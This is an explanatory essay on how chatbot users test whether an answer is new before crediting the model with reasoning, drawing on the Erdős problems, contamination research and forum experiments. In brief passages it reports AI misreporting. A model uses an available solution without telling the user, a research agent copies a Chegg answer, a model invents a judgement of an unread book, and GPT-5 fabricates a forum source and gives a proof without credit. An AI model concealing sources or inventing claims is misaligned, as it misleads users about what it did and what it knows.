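# How users check that an AI's answer is new before crediting it with reasoning, and why the checks mislead

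## What the check is supposed to rule out

When a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude gives a good answer to a hard question, it may have reproduced an answer that somebody had already written, or it may have worked one out. Many users care which it did, because they can learn little from a copied answer about what else the program can do. They cannot watch the program produce the answer, so they look for indirect evidence.

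Suppose a retired surveyor asks a chatbot how to divide an irregular field among three heirs so that each gets the same area and some road frontage. The reply is clear, and he confirms on paper that it is correct. He wonders whether it was copied from a website, so he searches the web for his question in three different wordings, reads about a page of results and finds nothing like it. He concludes that the model worked the answer out.

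The surveyor has carried out a novelty check, which is anything a user does to establish that a question or its answer was not available to the model beforehand. People with more at stake reason the same way. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student, posted a proof that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had produced for Problem 333, one of the many questions the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Barreto wrote that, as far as he and his collaborator knew, no human had resolved the problem before. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved it himself.

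### Where a model's answers come from

The language model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with code that uses them to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains the training with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's guesses are largely random. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over millions of sentences, until the model gives likely endings such as "right", "around" or "back" higher probabilities. Companies call this stage pre-training. In a further stage, post-training, they adjust the model to behave like an assistant. The finished model answers a question by repeating the same kind of prediction, adding one word or piece of a word (a token) each time.

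Training data is the text and other material a model learned from before release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, puts the text alone at more than ten trillion tokens. The sources include a public archive of web pages, code, licensed and private collections, chats from users who allowed it, text generated by other models, and physical texts the company acquired. AIAL, a Dublin research group, reviewed such summaries in August 2026 and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. The surveyor has no list to consult, so he searches the web instead.

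A model's weights can hold enough information to reproduce a passage from its training material word for word. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of this material, which is right in the sense that the weights contain no stored documents. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports tests of memorisation on 200 books and 14 models. The test gives a model 50 tokens from a book and measures the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. The test could extract little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised the majority of several books and all of a few.

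*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes information a model holds about a particular dataset, called unintended memorisation, from information about the process that generated the data, called generalisation. Storing "17 × 23 = 391" is memorisation, while learning how to multiply is generalisation. In the experiments, models memorised until their capacity was full, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and then memorisation fell as they began to generalise. The largest model trained had 1.5 billion parameters. If the same figure held for a model with 70 billion, its capacity would be roughly 30 gigabytes, well under one per cent of the space that ten trillion tokens of text take up. A model of that size trained on that much text could memorise a library and still have memorised almost none of its training data. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge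 gaps in AI models* describes a model's knowledge as uneven, solid on frequent topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones.

Recall of this kind uses only the weights. In a live web search, by contrast, the chatbot sends queries to a search engine while the user waits, then writes its answer partly from the text of the pages that come back. Many users get a search without asking for one. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may search automatically on every plan, even for people who have not signed in, and that it typically rewrites the question into more targeted queries before sending them to an outside search provider. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* adds that search tools are on by default for all models, and advises users to look for a search icon or cited web sources to tell whether search is on. The French company Mistral also has web search on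 by default in new conversations with its chatbot, Le Chat.

A live search can find the user's exact question along with its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied systems that run many searches in a row before they reply. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. In one run, another system, Tongyi Deep Research, found the answer on the homework site Chegg, abandoned the reasoning it had begun and used that answer instead. Tongyi scored 72 per cent on a second medical test, MedMCQA, without search and 87 per cent with it. Copied answers explain only part of such a gap, because search also finds facts that help a system work out the answer itself. The researchers estimated that leaked material inflated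 scores by no more than 4 per cent on any of their six tests.

The user may not learn that any of this has happened. In a related test of its own models, Anthropic (2026) sets programming tasks whose solution is already available on the computer, for instance in a newer version of the software, and measures how often the model uses that solution without telling the user. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Claude Sonnet 5.

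Timing also separates recall from search. A model's training cut-off is the date after which no material entered its main training data. An answer published later cannot be in the model's memory, but a live search can still find it. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives cut-offs of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These dates are less exact than they look. Anthropic's technical documentation distinguishes the cut-off of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Claude Opus 5 went on sale in the European Union on July 23, 2026. Anthropic trained it on datasets with several different cut-offs and collected some of the material as late as that month. A model can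 also get recent facts from the standing instructions that a company attaches to every conversation. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software, quotes a passage about a dispute over export controls from the instructions for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic included it because the events came after the model's cut-off, and the model would otherwise have had no information about them.

### The argument in five steps

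Retrieval means reproducing an existing answer, whether the model memorised it or found it in a live web search. Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps that would also work on other questions with the same structure. The surveyor wants to rule out retrieval so that he can credit the model with reasoning. Professional model testers have the same worry, which they call contamination. Training data is contaminated when it contains test questions, their answers or close equivalents, including reworded questions.

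Spelled out, his inference runs as follows.

1. I looked and found no earlier answer.
2. Had the model learned from one, I would have found it.
3. With no earlier answer to learn from, the model did not retrieve.
4. What was not retrieved was reasoned.
5. So the model will do well on other questions of this kind.

The opening line reports what the surveyor saw during an afternoon at a search engine, and there is no reason to doubt it. The later steps go beyond what he saw. Step 2 draws a conclusion about the model's past from his search. Step 3 infers what the model did on this occasion from what it had learned. Step 4 assumes that retrieval and reasoning are the only possibilities. Step 5 is worded as a conclusion, but it adds the premise that steps which worked on one field will work on the next. It is also the step that people act on, since the surveyor has already divided this field and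 wants to know whether to bring the program another.

If every step holds, the conclusion follows. If any step fails, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true. For example, someone may have posted the surveyor's exact problem on a farming forum in 2014, and the model may still be able to divide fields. Small doubts also add up. Someone who is 90% sure of each of steps 2 to 5, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

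Other novelty checks change the beginning of the argument, but from step 3 onwards it is the same as the surveyor's. A user who rewords the question hopes that a memorised answer will no longer fit it. A user who invents a puzzle skips the search and assumes that, because they wrote the question, no earlier answer exists.

There is a mirror image of the argument, popular with people whom chatbots do not impress. It starts from a question that the model answers well in its familiar form:

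1. I changed the question, and the model failed.
2. Had it reasoned the first time, it would have coped with the change.
3. So it was only reciting.
4. So it will do badly on other questions of this kind.

The surveyor's argument can lead people to credit a model with reasoning when it has reproduced a forum post. The reverse argument can lead them to dismiss a real ability as recitation because the model got one altered question wrong for an unrelated reason. The first mistake results in a badly divided field next month. After the second, people may leave a useful tool unused or assume that a capable system is harmless.

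### Three senses of "new"

When people say a question was new, they may mean that it was new to them, that it was absent from the training data, or that it required a new method. A question can be new in one of these senses but not the others.

Whether an answer is new to the user depends on what the user already knows and what their search finds. The website that collects Erdős's problems labels many of them "open". *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes an explanation of the label, which means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In December 2025, the researchers ran a Google system called Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked open. It correctly addressed 13 of them as Erdős intended them. For five of those, it did so by finding a solution that had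 already been published.

Users cannot directly see whether an answer was in the model's training data. For four more of the 13 problems, Aletheia produced a correct solution, but human checkers then found an earlier one in the literature. Feng and colleagues checked the system's logs to make sure it had not copied the published argument. They could not rule out that it had picked up the argument during training, perhaps through an intermediate source, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". A cleaner test uses questions whose answers have been kept off the internet from the start. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) used ten questions from their own mathematical research, whose solutions they had never posted. They did this because current systems search the literature so well that skill at search is hard to tell from skill at solving problems.

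A problem can pass both of those tests and still need no new idea. The last four of Aletheia's 13 were full or partial solutions that nobody had found in print, but one followed immediately from published results, and Feng and colleagues rate some of the four as student exercises for anyone who knows the literature. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test built from 68 problems that were open in August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods. They use the mathematician Terence Tao's idea of a spectrum, where at one end the model reproduces a solution from its training data, and towards the other it recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Even experts can find it hard to judge where a given solution lies.

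AI models do sometimes use new methods. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a solution that Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, got from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. The solution seems to use an approach nobody had tried on problems of that kind. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about points in a plane, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine notes that no one had successfully applied those tools to the conjecture before.

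Steps 2 and 3 of the surveyor's argument require that the answer was absent from the training data and that no live search supplied it, whereas his own search bears on whether the question was new to him. The method doesn't have to be new. A model that correctly multiplies two twelve-digit numbers nobody has multiplied before, using steps that would work on any other pair, has reasoned, even though children learn the same method at school.

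## How people test chatbots for novelty

The surveyor's web search is the most obvious novelty check, but frequent chatbot users have come up with others. They mostly describe them in blog posts and on discussion sites, sometimes within hours of a new model's release. These accounts are anecdotes, and most come from technical people, but they are worth reading because the testers explain what they did and the people who reply quickly point out what went wrong.

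On April 24, 2025, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked for prompts that stumped every AI model. The user was adding new models to a product named Kilo Code and hoped to collect the prompts in one place. The thread, *Ask HN* (2025), drew 253 comments. Some people posted their favourite prompts, and others urged them to stop.

### Obscure, altered and invented questions

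One commenter in the *Ask HN* thread had spent two years asking models to identify a film in which some children get hold of a small military helicopter. The film is *Defense Play*, from 1988, and until at least late 2024 no model named it consistently. They tended to suggest more popular films, such as *Fire Birds*, which has a large helicopter. The commenter had picked this film because Google found it straight away, so although the question was obscure, a model could have passed by retrieval alone. That suited the commenter, who wanted to know whether chatbots could replace a search engine, but it would not suit the surveyor.

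*Doctor Fry's test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more thorough attempt to find something a model could not have seen. The author bought a second-hand copy of *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's 1977 biography of a headmaster. The publisher had printed only 2,000 copies, and as far as the author could see, nobody had digitised it. Models correctly answered questions about Fry himself from scraps of information online, so the author asked about the text instead. Asked what it made of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the description was "slightly generous" and offered reasons why Winterbottom might have exaggerated. By the author's account, almost none of this matched the text, and the model never mentioned that it had no access to the book.

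The author wanted to see whether models admit ignorance, but a careful novelty check needs the same preparation. The result is a problem for step 4 of the surveyor's argument, which assumes that a model must have reasoned out whatever it did not retrieve. The model had no text to copy, and it made up a judgement. Someone who had not read the book might well have mistaken the reply for literary criticism.

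Another approach is to ask an altered question, which is a famous question with its names, numbers, wording or logic changed. In one old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured boy, "He's my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the *Ask HN* thread's version, the dead man is the patient's cousin, so the surgeon could be either parent and there is nothing left to explain. ChatGPT gave the traditional answer anyway, and other commenters reported that models defended it at length when challenged. Some human readers missed the change too. One pointed out that "mother" isn't strictly wrong, since the surgeon might well be the patient's mother.

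People also use pictures to test chatbots for novelty. In a Hacker News discussion of *AbsenceBench*, a user describes showing Claude the Kanizsa triangle, an optical illusion in which viewers see a triangle that isn't drawn. Claude recognised the image and began to summarise it. When the user rotated the image by 90 degrees and tried again in a new conversation, Claude didn't recognise it and miscounted the shapes. Claude may have recited a description the first time, but it may also be poor at counting shapes in pictures.

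Plain rewording changes how the user phrases a problem but not the problem itself. In the *Ask HN* thread, one user posted an invented question, "Tell me about the Marathon crater." No such crater exists, and the user considered "I don't know" the correct answer. Another commenter reworded the question to assume the crater existed, asking roughly when somebody had discovered it. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that a Mars rover had done so in April 2015, while OpenAI's o4-mini-high answered that it could find no crater of that name. However, Mars has a real Marathon Valley, which that rover explored, and some commenters thought the models were making a fair guess at what the user meant.

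A fresh question is one that was published after the company collected the model's training data, or was never published. To get one, many users make up small everyday puzzles, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

### Prompts that people keep to themselves

When someone on *Ask HN* requested prompts, the first reply was "No, please don't." The commenter kept a few prompts private to judge each new model, and feared that published ones would leak into training data. Others in the thread compared publishing prompts to handing out the answers before an exam. One mentioned FizzBuzz, a small programming exercise that employers used to weed out weak candidates until everybody learned to prepare for it. *Doctor Fry's test* also leaves out what GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong, so that the test still works on future models. Readers therefore can't check for themselves whether the model was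 wrong.

Some people in the thread thought the secrecy was unnecessary. One said that writing more such prompts was trivial, and another replied that it was getting harder because models could now answer the old ones. The essayist who writes as Gwern made a cleverer objection, based on the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". People had been passing it around for about a year and a half, and models had got it wrong for most of that time. Gwern argued that if OpenAI had trained on even one example with the answer, the model would have memorised it within weeks, so the company had probably filtered such examples out. The premise is doubtful, because one sentence among trillions of tokens may leave no trace in a model's weights. But the case shows that a question can be famous for a long time without models learning the answer.

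Even so, a private prompt is probably the best of the home-made checks. It takes little to prepare, and the biography of Dr Fry required only one trip to a bookshop and some patience. The user needs no help from the company, which matters when providers do not name the websites they crawl. A company can also tune its model to pass a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not one it has never seen. These are advantages over a published score, at least for someone who wants to know whether this month's model is better than last month's at the things they care about.

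The prompt stays private only until the user types it into a chatbot. One Hacker News user warned that anyone who had already tried a problem on a model might have handed it over for training. Others replied that business accounts keep chats out of training by default and that personal users can switch training off. A sceptic answered that outsiders can't verify this. The worry has some basis, since Anthropic says its training sources include chats from users who gave permission. But a model can learn less from a question alone than from a question with its answer, so the greater risk comes from users who correct the model's mistakes in the chat.

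A puzzle can also leak more directly, through the memory feature that many chatbots use to carry details from one conversation into the next. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, found that some people thought of this memory as an extension of the training data, while others believed it lasted only for a single conversation. People in the second group start a new chat to "reset" the model. If memory is on, the model may still have details from their first attempt at a private puzzle when they try it again.

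Somebody on Hacker News proposed asking a chatbot whether God can create something so heavy that he can't lift it. The reply was that philosophers have already written a great deal about this, and that a few of their answers mashed together would look just like reasoning. That objection is fair for questions with a large literature and no agreed answer, where readers judge an answer mainly by its coherence. It is weaker for the surveyor's question, because combining solutions for two other fields would almost certainly give the heirs unequal shares, and the surveyor would notice when he checked the areas.

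### Forty-nine spells out of fifty

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could take in about a million tokens of text at once. HellsMaddy (2026) posted the announcement on Hacker News under the title *Claude Opus 4.6*, and a few hours later a user named ck_one reported a test in the comments. The user had given the model the first four Harry Potter books, about 733,000 tokens, and asked it to find every spell. The model listed 49 of the 50 "officially documented" spells, and ck_one called the result "Freaking impressive!"

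Other users soon replied that lists of the spells are all over the web, and linked to some. The tester answered that the model had not used web search, but the critics meant that it had learned the lists in training. It may have learned the books too. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word for word* reports an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, reproduced the first book almost completely.

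People then ran a control by asking the model for the spells without giving it the books. When the tester also tried this, the model missed roughly 13 to 15 of the 50. One user in HellsMaddy's thread got 42 spells, another 130, and a third exactly 50. The third user had told the model that there were 50 to find, and the model's output included a warning that some entries might come from the films or from a later book. The raw counts therefore don't measure how many spells were right.

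The tester's own comparison is the most informative because the same person did both runs. The model named 49 spells with the books and about 36 without them, so it seems to have read at least some of the spells in the books. Another commenter suggested instead that long passages of Harry Potter make a model more likely to recall everything it has learned about Harry Potter, including fan lists. Both explanations predict a better score with the books.

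The only spell the model failed to list was "Slugulus Eructo", which makes the victim vomit slugs. A reader searched all seven books and found neither word. The slug scene is there, but it doesn't name the spell, and a large fan site attributes the name to a Lego video game. The answer key had evidently come from the sort of list the critics were describing. A model reciting such a list might be expected to include the slug spell, so the miss is slight evidence that the model was reading the text.

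Several people in HellsMaddy's thread proposed replacing the spell names with invented ones, or adding a 51st spell, as a cleaner test of what the model would list. Others objected that odd new names might stand out and make the task easier, and that a model that knew the books well might remember where each spell occurs even if it was renamed. One commenter therefore suggested using a book published after the model's training cut-off. People who quiz a chatbot about last week's news rely on the same idea, though it can fail if the chatbot searches the web. Another commenter had already been trying obscure fiction, and said Google's Gemini 3 Pro "did not fare very well" on it.

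The only recorded repeat with altered text seems to be in *Stop Trusting AI With Your Data. It Doesn't Read, It PRETENDS* (2026), from AI Fire, a newsletter that also sells AI courses. According to the newsletter, researchers gave all seven books to several models, and Claude returned 407 mentions of 82 different spells. The researchers then added two invented spells to the story: Fumbus, which makes its target float an inch off the ground, and Driplo, which rains on one person. No model listed either. AI Fire concludes that the models had been reciting from memory all along.

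This account is worth following up, but it isn't an established finding. The newsletter identifies the researchers only as being on Hacker News. The seven books come to about 1.75 million tokens by ck_one's estimate, far more than Claude Opus 4.6 could take in at once. A model with a similar limit would have received the text in pieces or through a search tool, and may never have seen the new passages. Models also overlook small details in the middle of long documents, as the newsletter explains, so even a model that did read the text could have missed Fumbus.

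Somebody in HellsMaddy's thread suggested the easiest check, asking the model whether it was using the books or its memory. Another user replied that a model has no knowledge of its own workings and would make up a plausible story about them. *Doctor Fry's test* gives this some support. When its author repeated the question with a request for humility, only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning settings produced an answer acknowledging that the model could not access the book.

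Looking at what the chatbot does can be more useful than asking it. Another user in HellsMaddy's thread uploaded screenshots of sheet music and asked ChatGPT to convert them into a text notation. The results seemed impressive until the user read the progress notes that appear while the program works, which showed that the model had read the title, *Ode to Joy*, and searched the web for an existing transcription.

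### Alexander's open invitation

In *AMA (Ask Machines Anything)* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, invited readers to send in questions. He promised to put those of at least twenty people to Claude Opus 4.6, and asked them to say whether the answers surprised them. His theory was that people disagree about what AI can already do because sceptics won't pay for the better models, so they form their views from Google's automatic summaries and screenshots of embarrassing mistakes. Such a view is a capability impression, a person's belief about what a model can do, formed from a few encounters or reports.

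The questions were to be "too hard to Google immediately" but within what people already know. Ideally, somebody could answer them with an hour of searching, several sources and a spreadsheet. Alexander also promised to show the first result and keep any follow-up in the same chat so that readers could see all of it. This matters because someone who asks a question in ten different ways and posts the best reply can make a weak model look strong, and checking that the question is new doesn't prevent that.

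Alexander allowed and encouraged web search. During the test, he set Claude to think hard and search the web when there was any chance that it might otherwise make something up. No single page would contain an answer that met his criterion, but several pages would contain parts of it, and Claude could search for them. The test therefore mainly measured usefulness, and it was fair because his readers could use the same settings. It could show that Claude finds and combines information well. Alexander wasn't asking the surveyor's question, which is how Claude would do on a problem with nothing to find.

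### What users think they are testing

All of these testers have some idea of how a chatbot produces its answers, and the check makes sense only if that idea is roughly right. Researchers call such ideas folk theories. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes them as intuitive, informal and often partial explanations that guide what people do with a technology, and adds that experts have them too.

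*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's folk theories of chatbots, including where they think a chatbot's knowledge comes from. People built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", comparing chatbots to familiar objects, and drawing conclusions from what a chatbot did when they tried it. The theories then shaped how they used it. A novelty check is therefore somewhat circular, because users choose it based on a theory they got from earlier trials of the same kind. In a poll discussed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45 per cent of Americans thought a chatbot looks up exact answers in a database. Someone who believes this will naturally look for the stored answer, and when they don't find it, reasoning may seem the only explanation left.

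Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, asked 16 people to think aloud while carrying out four search tasks with chatbots. All of them already used chatbots for searching, and on average they rated their technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10, but most understood the program too abstractly to explain how it had arrived at a particular answer. Some pictured its sources as both a loose mass of text and an orderly database. Many also used a web search to make up for the chatbot's failings, which to an observer would look just like the surveyor's check.

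CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people lack words for how chatbots process information and fall back on human ones such as "thinking". In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for faulty or unfair responses from a chatbot. Participants often failed to find the problems they expected, and their trust in the chatbot generally rose whether or not they found any. The researchers think one likely reason is that users tend to take a chatbot's output as deliberate and reasoned, an assumption that words like "thinking" may encourage. Users who already assume this will need little evidence from a novelty check to credit the chatbot with reasoning.

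No study seems to have measured how often users check whether a chatbot's answer already existed. Work such as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) looks at when people check that an answer is correct, but a correct answer can still be copied.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a count. It surveyed 51 people about "vibe-testing", the habit of judging a model by trying one's own prompts on it. Of these, 82 per cent had done it, and some kept a set of prompts to reuse. But the respondents were volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit, and only 6 per cent were non-technical. When asked how they judged the results, 92 per cent named correctness and 59 per cent clarity. The researchers also examined 40 public comparisons of models and listed 18 things that such testers vary or pay attention to, from the tone of a reply to how well it fits into their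 work. The list does not include whether the answer already existed elsewhere. Perhaps few people who test models this way care about that, or perhaps the researchers filed it under something else.

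## Why a failed search does not show that no answer existed

The surveyor did at least look for an earlier answer. To draw a conclusion about the model from that search, he assumes in step 2 of his argument that if the model had learned from an earlier answer, he would have found that answer too. This would require a search engine to show him nearly everything in the model's training data, and search engines show far less than that.

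### What a search engine leaves out

A search engine can return only pages in its index, the store of pages its crawler has visited. Crawlers skip pages whose owners block them and rarely find pages that nothing links to. The engine also ranks its results, so if the one page that solves the surveyor's problem comes fortieth, behind pages from estate agents and inheritance lawyers, someone who reads only the first page of results will miss it.

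Companies gather training data by other routes. Say the answer was on a farming forum in 2014, and the forum closed in 2019. The search engine has probably dropped the dead pages, but a public archive of the web may have kept a copy, and companies train on such archives. People can lose track even of their own pages. The mathematician Martin Hairer overlooked a partial proof of his *First Proof* question in an archived copy of his own website, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

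Some material was never freely online, such as the licensed collections and physical texts in Anthropic's training data. A worked example on page 212 of a surveying textbook could be in the training data even though a search engine shows only the publisher's description of the book. The engine may also index the abstract of a paywalled journal article but not the section with the solution. Synthetic data, which is text that other models have generated, may never have been on any website. A company can have another model write thousands of geometry problems with solutions to train its own model, and nobody outside the company can search them.

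The surveyor also searched in English and in his own words. A Polish manual for land registrars may solve his problem, and a model trained on Polish text may be able to use what it learned there when it answers in English. A mathematician may also have solved the problem in a paper about cutting polygons into equal areas, without using the words "field", "heir" or "road".

A user who finds an answer online hasn't shown that the model learned from it either, because the page may have gone up after the training cut-off, and companies discard much of what they crawl. Searching the training data itself would be better, but tools for this exist only for models whose makers have released the data.

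### How much a failed search is worth

A failed search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often such a search would find an answer that existed. Suppose the surveyor starts out 70% confident that an answer was in the training data, and his search would find such an answer 40% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

Among 1,000 questions like his, 700 would have answers in the training data. His search would find 280 of those answers and miss 420. It would also fail on the other 300 questions, where there was nothing to find. That makes 720 failed searches, and in 420 of them, or about 58%, the answer would be in the training data. His failed search therefore lowers the probability that the answer was in the training data only from 70% to about 58%.

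If the search would find an existing answer 95% of the time, it misses only 35 of the 700. It then fails 335 times, and the answer was in the training data in about 10% of those cases. Writing p for the chance before the search and s for the find rate, the general formula, a case of Bayes' rule, is:

chance after a failed search = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The table gives the result for a few other starting points, again with made-up numbers.

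| Chance before the search | Find rate 40% | Find rate 80% | Find rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 64% | 31% |
| 70% | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 8% | 2% |

The formula assumes that the search finds nothing whenever the training data contained no answer. But the search might find an answer that the company never collected. That possibility makes a failed search slightly weaker evidence than the table suggests.

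The surveyor tried three wordings, but all three may have failed for the same reason. If each had an independent 40% chance of finding an existing answer, all three would miss it only about 22% of the time, and the 70% would fall to about 34%. But if the answer is in a book that the search engine has never indexed, all three searches will fail, and the second and third add no evidence to the first.

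### Ten problems "open for decades"

People rarely find out whether their search missed something. Mathematicians sometimes do, because they publish their problems and argue about who solved them first.

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the website of Erdős's problems and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He had usually found references to solutions for such problems by searching Google long enough. This time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him one. According to Scientific American, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they looked for other lost solutions.

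In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave GPT-5 a link or screenshot for every problem marked open and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the label. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. The researchers saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

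Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", that it had made progress on 11 others, and that all of them had been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes his explanation that GPT-5 had found references he didn't know about. "Open" on his site meant that he hadn't seen a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake.

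Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had been closer to the truth a few days earlier, on October 11, when he posted that GPT-5 had solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, quotes Bubeck's later explanation that he had meant this as a joke.

Weil's post could lead readers to credit GPT-5 with ten proofs it hadn't produced, but some of the criticism was wrong in the opposite direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. But the researchers had asked it for existing solutions, and it had given them references. Readers of Olson's column could miss that it had found papers professional mathematicians had overlooked.

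The papers were hard to find for different reasons. Erdős and a co-author had posed Problem 339 among many others in a 100-page article, and about 700 later works cite that article. Someone looking for the solution would have had to work out which of those works to read. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot.

The solution to Problem 515 was hard to find because it was written in different vocabulary from the problem. Erdős asked about paths along which a certain integral stays finite, and integrals are hard to search for. The paper that settles the question proves a more general result about subharmonic functions and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. Even after finding the paper, the researchers had to check that its definition of "subharmonic" was broad enough to cover Erdős's case.

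Problem 1043, which dates from 1958, concerns the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. The question is whether there is always a straight line on which this region casts a shadow of length 2 or less. In a 1961 paper, the mathematician Pommerenke showed that there isn't by describing a region, based on a five-pointed star, whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction. The result appears in a brief comment between two theorems, and even the paper's review in MathSciNet, a standard database of mathematical literature, doesn't mention it. Most of the work behind the comment was in his earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that the researchers could check the argument.

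Titles don't help much either. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 before he found a published solution in a paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős". An answer can even predate its question. Feng and colleagues mention Problem 707, which Erdős posed decades after an offhand example from 1947 had disproved it.

On the page for one open problem, *Erdős Problem #486*, Bloom now warns visitors to his site that the "open" label reflects his current belief, and he asks them to search the literature themselves before they spend much effort on a solution.

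### A proof that two experts took for new

GPT-5 supplied sources for the Erdős problems because the researchers asked for them. Bubeck and colleagues also include an account from two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked for an answer and got one without a source.

Their question is how many parity checks it takes to reject every network of n points that consists of a single clique. A parity check picks some of the possible links between points and requires that an even number of them be present. A clique is a group of two or more points with every possible link between them.

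With three points, one check on all three possible links is enough. A clique of two points has one link and a clique of three has three, so both have an odd number and fail. With four points, a clique of all four has six links and passes, so a second check is needed. A simple argument using randomly chosen checks shows that about n checks are always enough for n points. Guruswami and Gopalan knew of no proof that far fewer would be too few.

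The two men put the question to GPT-5 without having thought much about it themselves. At first the model kept answering n and gave faulty arguments for it. One argument included the false claim that one of the men had asked the question on an online forum and received the answer n. When they challenged another argument, the model gave an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are needed. The proof turns each check into a quadratic equation and applies the Chevalley–Warning theorem, a classical result about systems of equations. If there are too few checks, some group of points satisfies all the equations, and its clique passes.

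The two men then found, without GPT-5, a method that uses exactly n/2 checks, rounded down. That settled a question they had been curious about for years, and they were excited that half of the answer had come from an AI. Soon afterwards they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was identical to his.

Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 appears to have reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. This is the most likely explanation, because the proofs match closely and Alon's paper had been online for a long time, but it isn't certain. On other attempts the model set up the quadratic equations correctly and then derived a weaker bound from them, which is a little odd if it had memorised the whole proof, although a partial memory would explain it. Whether the model remembered the proof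 doesn't matter for step 2, because an answer existed and two specialists with a long-standing interest in the question didn't know about it.

The researchers later tried the problem again with GPT-5 Pro, using a prompt that began, "Do you know anything about the following question?" The model gave the exact answer, sketched both halves of the proof and cited the relevant theorem in Alon's paper. The new wording, which asked what the model knew before asking for a solution, may have helped, but the researchers had also switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro and already knew that a paper existed. Nobody can say whether the same request would have produced Alon's name on the first day. Still, asking a chatbot for earlier work in a new conversation takes a minute, and it would be foolish to announce a discovery without doing so.

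### Failed searches as certificates

The surveyor could reply that if GPT-5 can find a side comment in a 1961 paper, a GPT-5 search that finds nothing should count for much more than a fruitless afternoon with a search engine. Bloom, Tao and others soon began to report on the Erdős website when GPT-5 and other models had found no existing solution to a problem. Bubeck and colleagues describe these reports as a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in the published literature.

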